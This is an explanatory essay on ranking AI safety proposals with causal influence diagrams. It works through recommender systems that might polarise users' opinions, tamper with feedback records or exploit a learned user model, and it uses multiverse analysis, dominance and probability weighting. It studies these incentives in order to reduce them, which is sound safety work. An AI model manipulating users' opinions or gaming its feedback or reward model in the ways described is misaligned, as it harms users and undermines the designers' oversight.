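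Language models can suggest arrows that an analyst has overlooked, but their suggestions aren't evidence that the arrows exist. Zheng and colleagues argue that language models should help with tasks such as checking data and explaining methods, and should not supply arrows or their directions. A suggestion may reflect common beliefs in the model's training text or the wording of the prompt. A false suggestion wastes some of the analyst's time, but wrongly ruling out an arrow could hide an incentive. An analyst can therefore add a language model's suggestions to the list of arrows to check, but should rule out an arrow only because of a physical fact or a measured limit on its strength.

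## Ranking safety proposals across several plausible diagrams

A designer choosing between safety proposals has to compare diagrams of different systems, and researchers disagree about how much such comparisons mean. In the online discussion of the 2019 paper that compares safety frameworks, a critic objected that its diagrams divided algorithms into boxes too differently to be compared meaningfully. The critic's example was the diagrams for assistance games and for *iterated distillation and amplification*. In the latter, weaker AI systems answer simple sub-questions, a person combines the answers, and a stronger system learns to give the combined answer directly. Everitt replied that the mismatch comes from the proposals themselves, because an assistance game is a broad idea (a system should somehow infer what people want from what they do), while iterated distillation and amplification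 includes a fairly detailed training rule.

The paper's comparison of reward modelling with assistance games raises the same difficulty. In both, a system learns what a person wants, and Everitt and colleagues note that the two diagrams are closely related if one reads the human's actions in the assistance game as feedback. But in reward modelling, the person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. In an assistance game, the preferences determine the reward directly, and the human's actions affect the next state. The robot never sees the reward, so it may still be unsure at the end of the episode how well it did.

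Suppose the designers worry that the system will alter the record of what the person said or did. The reward modelling diagram contains the path action → feedback → reward, so a tampering incentive is possible. The assistance game diagram has no node for the record. If the analyst adds one, the path is action → record → robot's later action → state → reward. Because this path runs through the robot's later action, the robot's only reason to influence the record is to make it more informative, as with the recommender that opened with a quiz.

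But engineers might build the assistance game by fitting a reward estimate to the record and training the robot to maximise that estimate. The diagram then contains the path action → record → estimated reward, as in reward modelling. Until the engineers say how they will build it, the analyst should mark the verdict "open".

Comparing whole diagrams, for example by counting their paths, would be meaningless. It is more defensible to compare what they imply about a single variable that appears in every diagram. Correctly removing other chance nodes doesn't change whether a diagram shows an incentive to control that variable, so one proposal can have twenty nodes and another five. Merging nodes is riskier because it can create false paths. An analyst who draws a favourite proposal in detail and reduces its rival to three nodes is therefore more likely to find a control incentive in the rival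 that doesn't exist.

### A procedure

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) suggests repeating the incentive analysis for several possible structures when the right one is uncertain, since each analysis is simple. It doesn't explain how to combine the results. There appears to be no published ranking of safety proposals across several diagrams, or published method for producing one. The procedure below borrows from statistics, where estimates can also depend on modelling choices.

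1. Fix the variable of concern, including the time at which it matters, and say what will count as an incentive on it.
2. List the modelling choices that are uncertain.
3. Discard combinations of choices that can't occur together, and write down why.
4. Read each proposal's verdict in each remaining diagram.
5. Compare the proposals' verdicts.

In the second step, it helps to separate uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the design. Holtman points out that a model can be a theory or a specification. Suppose a model of a dice game adds up two dice, and someone rolls two ones but records a score of 12. This refutes the model if it is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has broken the rules. Similarly, whether a post changes a user's opinion before the click is a question about the world. But the engineers choose which data to use to fit a user model, so they may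 be able to settle that part of the design instead of estimating how likely each option is.

Some combinations in the third step are impossible. If opinion affects a click and the click affects the same opinion, the diagram has a cycle, which causal influence diagrams don't allow. Designers also can't select the version with the most clicks over a year if a privacy rule deletes all click records after each session.

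Deciding which possible diagrams are plausible is harder, and statisticians argue about the same problem. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers estimate an effect under many combinations of data and modelling choices, called specifications, and report all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends a scheme by Del Giudice and Gangestad that sorts choices by whether their options are equivalent, not equivalent, or uncertain to the researcher. For incentive diagrams, the options of drawing a learned reward model as its own node or leaving it out are often equivalent, so one version is enough. A diagram with a single time step is wrong for a system that plans a hundred steps ahead, so the analyst should drop it. The analyst needs separate diagrams only for the uncertain choices.

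People with a stake in the result may disagree about which diagrams to drop. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes a similar dispute over a political science study with billions of specifications. A critic, Katrin Auspurg, applied explicit rules for justified models to one of the study's applications, and only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed. The research team replied that what counts as justified is contested. Okubo thinks both sides have a point, because some of the rules require causal claims that the data can't supply. A team that favours one safety proposal may find the diagrams in which it does badly implausible, which is why the procedure requires written reasons for dropping a diagram.

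### Three recommenders and four diagrams

Suppose a platform is choosing between three recommenders.

- A maximises real clicks over many steps.
- B maximises the clicks that a user model predicts for the whole session.
- C maximises the real click on the current post.

The variable of concern is the user's opinion after the first post. An incentive counts as possible if a path runs from the system's decision through opinion to its score, or if a component that engineers fitted to people's reactions carries the effect of opinion into the score. The analyst is unsure about three things and draws four diagrams.

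1. The user clicks before the opinion moves, and engineers fit the user model with opinion held at its starting value.
2. As in diagram 1, but the opinion moves before the click.
3. As in diagram 1, but engineers fit the user model to users whose opinions have already shifted in response to posts.
4. As in diagram 1, but designers train several versions and keep the one with the most long-run real clicks.

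| Is an incentive on opinion possible? | Diagram 1 | Diagram 2 | Diagram 3 | Diagram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real clicks over many steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: predicted session clicks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: current real click | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The earlier two-step example shows how these verdicts can translate into behaviour. For A, every diagram has the path from the first post through opinion to later clicks, and in that example the path made a polarising start the better strategy.

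As in the earlier one-step diagrams, C posts calm content if the click comes first and polarises if the opinion changes first. Diagram 3 makes no difference to C because C doesn't use the user model.

B's choice of posts depends on the data behind the user model. With opinion held at its starting value, the model predicts 1.00 clicks for a session of two calm posts and 0.90 if the first is polarising. These predictions are the same in diagram 2, because the model ignores changes of opinion no matter when they happen. In diagram 3, the predictions match the real totals of 1.04 for a calm start and 1.14 for a polarising one, so B starts with a polarising post.

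Diagram 4 adds the designers' choice of version as a decision that serves long-run clicks, which makes an incentive possible for all three recommenders.

B gets a "yes" in diagram 3 only because of the second part of the definition, since the strict path criterion gives "no" there. Under that criterion, B would have a possible incentive only in diagram 4 and would do at least as well as C in every diagram. The definition of an incentive can therefore determine the ranking, so the analyst should choose the definition before looking at the verdicts.

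### Reading the verdicts with software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that can automate much of the fourth step. The analyst lists the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and utilities, and a function then returns the variables that admit an instrumental control incentive. The examples include the recommenders rewarded for real and for predicted clicks, and the function flags the user's later opinion only when the reward is for real clicks. The analyst can add or remove an arrow in code and run the check again, so producing 12 verdicts, or 1,200, takes little effort once the diagrams exist.

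The library can also generate random diagrams, which are useful for testing general claims but not for judging which diagrams are plausible. For instance, an analyst could look for a counterexample to the rule that removing a chance node never changes the control verdict on the other nodes.

Version 0.8.2 of the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* analyses incentives only in diagrams with a single decision, so to check A, the analyst has to draw its whole policy as one decision. In diagram 4, the decision has to be the designers' choice of version. For B in diagram 3, *PyCID* would return "no" because it applies the strict path criterion.

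### Dominance and the worst case

A proposal *dominates* another if it is never worse and is better in at least one diagram. B dominates A because it does better in diagrams 1 and 2 and equally well in the others. C also dominates A because it does better in diagrams 1 and 3 and equally well in the others. Neither B nor C dominates the other, since B is better in diagram 2 and C is better in diagram 3. If the only concern is influence on opinion, the platform can drop A without deciding how likely each diagram is.

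A worst-case comparison ranks each proposal by its worst result in any diagram. All three proposals tie because diagram 4 allows an incentive for each. Leaving out diagram 4 doesn't break the tie, since B still fails in diagram 3 and C in diagram 2.

Statisticians make similar comparisons when several causal graphs are compatible with the data. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) describes a method that estimates which graphs fit the data equally well, then calculates the effect of one variable on another in each graph and reports all the answers. *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) explains that the smallest and largest answers are bounds on the effect. This is a form of *partial identification*, in which the data and assumptions narrow an effect to a range instead of a single value. In the recommender example, A's range contains only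 "yes", while the ranges for B and C run from "no" to "yes".

*Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint* (2018) ranks variables by the lower bound, the smallest size each variable's effect could have in any compatible graph. This helps researchers looking for real causes avoid spending time on effects that may not exist. A safety analyst is usually more worried about missing an incentive that does exist, so the upper bound matters more, and by that standard the three recommenders are equal.

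The analyst might instead put all the uncertainty into one diagram. An appendix to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* shows how to represent an unknown relationship by adding an unobserved node that determines it. The combined diagram would need every arrow from all four. A proposal would look at least as bad in it as in the worst of the four, and sometimes worse, because a path could combine arrows from different diagrams. The unobserved node also represents something the system doesn't know when it decides. The analyst may be unsure whether opinions move before clicks, but a recommender with millions of users will probably adapt to whichever is true.

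### Weighing the diagrams

If the analyst can say how likely each diagram is, adding the probabilities of the diagrams with a "yes" gives the probability that an incentive is possible. Suppose diagrams 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

- A: 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0
- B: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3
- C: 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

B ranks above C only because diagram 2 has more weight than diagram 3. B and C score the same in diagrams 1 and 4, so the weights of those diagrams don't affect their order. If diagram 3 had a weight of 0.3 and diagram 2 a weight of 0.2, the totals for B and C would swap.

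A *sensitivity analysis* varies an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. If the analyst can say only that the weight of diagram 2 is between 0.2 and 0.4 and that of diagram 3 is between 0.1 and 0.3, either recommender could come first. If all four weights were drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, each recommender would come first half the time. Evidence about when opinions move and whose clicks the engineers used to fit the model would help decide the ranking. Better evidence about the selection of versions would change both totals equally, so it would not affect which recommender comes first.

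The weights have to come from a judgement about the world, not from counting diagrams. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), the specifications are those a researcher considers admissible, and their frequencies can't be directly interpreted as probabilities. With equal weights on the four diagrams, B and C tie at 0.5. But an analyst might draw three versions of diagram 2, in which opinion moves while the user reads the headline, the text or the comments. Weighting all six diagrams equally gives B 2/6 and C 4/6, although nothing about the recommenders has changed. *Making Uncertainty Visible* warns that including many nearly identical specifications can also make a result look more robust than it is.

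Even with good weights, a total can hide why results disagree. Okubo proposes stating rival causal assumptions as a small set of graphs and reporting the results separately for each. In one of his examples, pooling all the specifications makes the effect of union membership on wages look fragile, because about one in five estimates is negative. The disagreement is mainly about whether occupation and industry influence who joins a union or are affected by membership. Under each of six candidate graphs that allow an estimate, the effect is positive and statistically significant.

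A seventh graph in the same example allows no valid estimate from the available data, but Okubo keeps it on the list. An analyst can likewise list a diagram with several strategic agents, even though the single-decision criterion gives no result for it. Leaving that diagram out would make the remaining results look more complete than they are.

Another of Okubo's examples, on job training, shows why it helps to discard bad specifications first. Estimates of the training's effect on earnings ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The large negative estimates came from specifications that ignored people's earnings before the programme, and Okubo found no causal account of who joined that would justify leaving them out. The graphs that treated earlier earnings as a common cause gave estimates close to +$1,000.

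Multiverse researchers also disagree about whether to interpret individual specifications or a pooled result. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a review by Modrák that found about a quarter of multiverse analyses focused on the pooled estimate. For safety proposals, the individual verdicts are more useful because a designer can act on them. For example, a total of 0.3 for B doesn't show that fitting the user model more carefully would reduce it to 0.1.

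### Finding the choice that matters

A *specification curve* plots the result of every specification above a grid that marks the choices behind it. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) uses one to reanalyse an earlier study. One technical setting made little difference, since its marks were spread evenly across good and bad matches with the original result. The choice of how to model time made a large difference. Only a few specifications led to a result like the original.

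The recommender example is small enough to work through by hand. Three yes-or-no choices give eight combinations, and the table covers four. The other four combine at least two of the changes, and in each of them A, B and C all get a "yes". The order of click and opinion never changes B's verdict, and the data behind the user model never change C's. Selection by long-run clicks gives all three a "yes" regardless of the other two choices.

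This pattern suggests a fourth recommender, D, which maximises the click that the user model predicts for the current post. D has B's protection against opinions that change before the click and C's protection against a model fitted to influenced users. It gets a "no" in diagrams 1, 2 and 3 and a "yes" in diagram 4. Its total is 0.1 with the earlier weights, and it dominates both B and C.

The "no" in diagram 3 holds only if the engineers fit the model to data from posts assigned to users at random. Otherwise, users who have seen many polarising posts may also be the ones shown the next one, and the model's estimate of that post's effect would include clicks caused by earlier changes of opinion.

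D's weakness appears only under a combination of modelling choices that is in none of the four diagrams. If opinions move before the click and the engineers also fit the model to influenced users, the predicted click for the current post includes that post's effect on opinion, so D has the same problem as the others. An analyst who changes only one choice at a time would miss this.

Suppose the three changes are independent, with probability 0.3 that opinion moves first, 0.2 that engineers fit the model to influenced users, and 0.1 that designers select by long-run clicks. The probability that an incentive is possible is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 for B and 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37 for C. D has two protections, and either is enough unless selection undoes both, so its probability is 1 − 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.15. Holtman recommends this kind of redundancy for any potentially powerful system, with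 several safety mechanisms and layers of oversight that are unlikely to fail at the same time. The calculation would be too optimistic if the same careless team was likely to misjudge both the order of events and the training data.

### What a "yes" or "no" leaves out

Ranking proposals by their verdicts treats a tiny incentive and a large one as equal. Suppose that a polarising post makes three in ten moderate users extreme instead of six in ten, that extreme opinions are permanent, and that a session has three posts. In diagram 2, C's expected clicks are 0.54 from a calm post and 0.52 from a polarising one, so it posts calm content despite the "yes" in the table. In diagram 3, B's expected clicks are about 1.67 from a session that opens with a polarising post and 1.62 from one with only calm posts, so it still polarises. B gains from polarising because its influence on opinion affects two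 later clicks, whereas C's affects only one.

If selection in diagram 4 leads to polarising under both proposals, the probability that the platform ends up with a recommender that polarises users is 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. C now ranks ahead of B, although the weights are the same as before.

In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed a measure of the size of control incentives as a likely extension of PyCID. The library can already find an optimal policy and its expected utility once the analyst supplies the probabilities, which is enough for a comparison like this one. Obtaining those probabilities is the hard part. If they are uncertain, the analyst can look for the threshold at which each recommender starts to polarise. In diagram 2, C starts to polarise when a polarising post makes more than 35% of moderate users extreme. In diagram 3, with three posts per session, the threshold for B is about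 23%.

The verdicts also don't show how many clicks a safer proposal loses. With the original numbers, A gets 1.14 clicks over two posts in diagram 1, while B and C get 1.04, about 9% fewer. But with B and C, five fewer users in ten hold extreme opinions after the first post. A would be the better choice only for a platform willing to accept one more user with extreme opinions for every extra fifth of a click.

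B and C can also differ in how many clicks they get. Suppose a misleading headline gets a click with probability 0.60 but annoys users so much that half of them leave before the next post. If opinions don't change, the headline followed by a calm post gets an average of 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.85 clicks, while two calm posts get 1.00. C chooses the misleading headline because it ignores the next post. B chooses the calm posts if its user model predicts that people will leave.

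A ranking based only on incentives would favour systems that do nothing useful. A recommender that picks posts by coin toss, and that exists in only one version, has no incentive on opinion in any of the four diagrams, so it dominates A, B and C. Yet with the original numbers, its first post makes 35% of moderate users extreme, compared with 10% for a recommender that posts calm content. This change in opinion is a side effect, which the incentive verdicts don't cover.

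Finally, designers may care about variables other than opinion. If engineers refit B's user model during each session from that session's clicks, B has the path post → click record → user model → predicted clicks, and it may gain by showing posts that lead the model to overestimate later clicks. C has no such incentive because its score doesn't depend on the model. C may also have other advantages. Holtman argues that a short planning horizon makes a system easier to oversee, because the system won't develop capabilities that are useful only later. Holtman also argues that a short horizon makes mistakes in the reward function about the distant future less dangerous.

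The designers can repeat the procedure for each variable they care about. One proposal then dominates another only if it is never worse on any variable in any diagram, which becomes rarer as they add variables. The designers already couldn't rank B and C by dominance when opinion was the only variable. Adding the click records gives C an advantage but doesn't remove its problem in diagram 2, so the platform would still have to decide how much each kind of influence matters.
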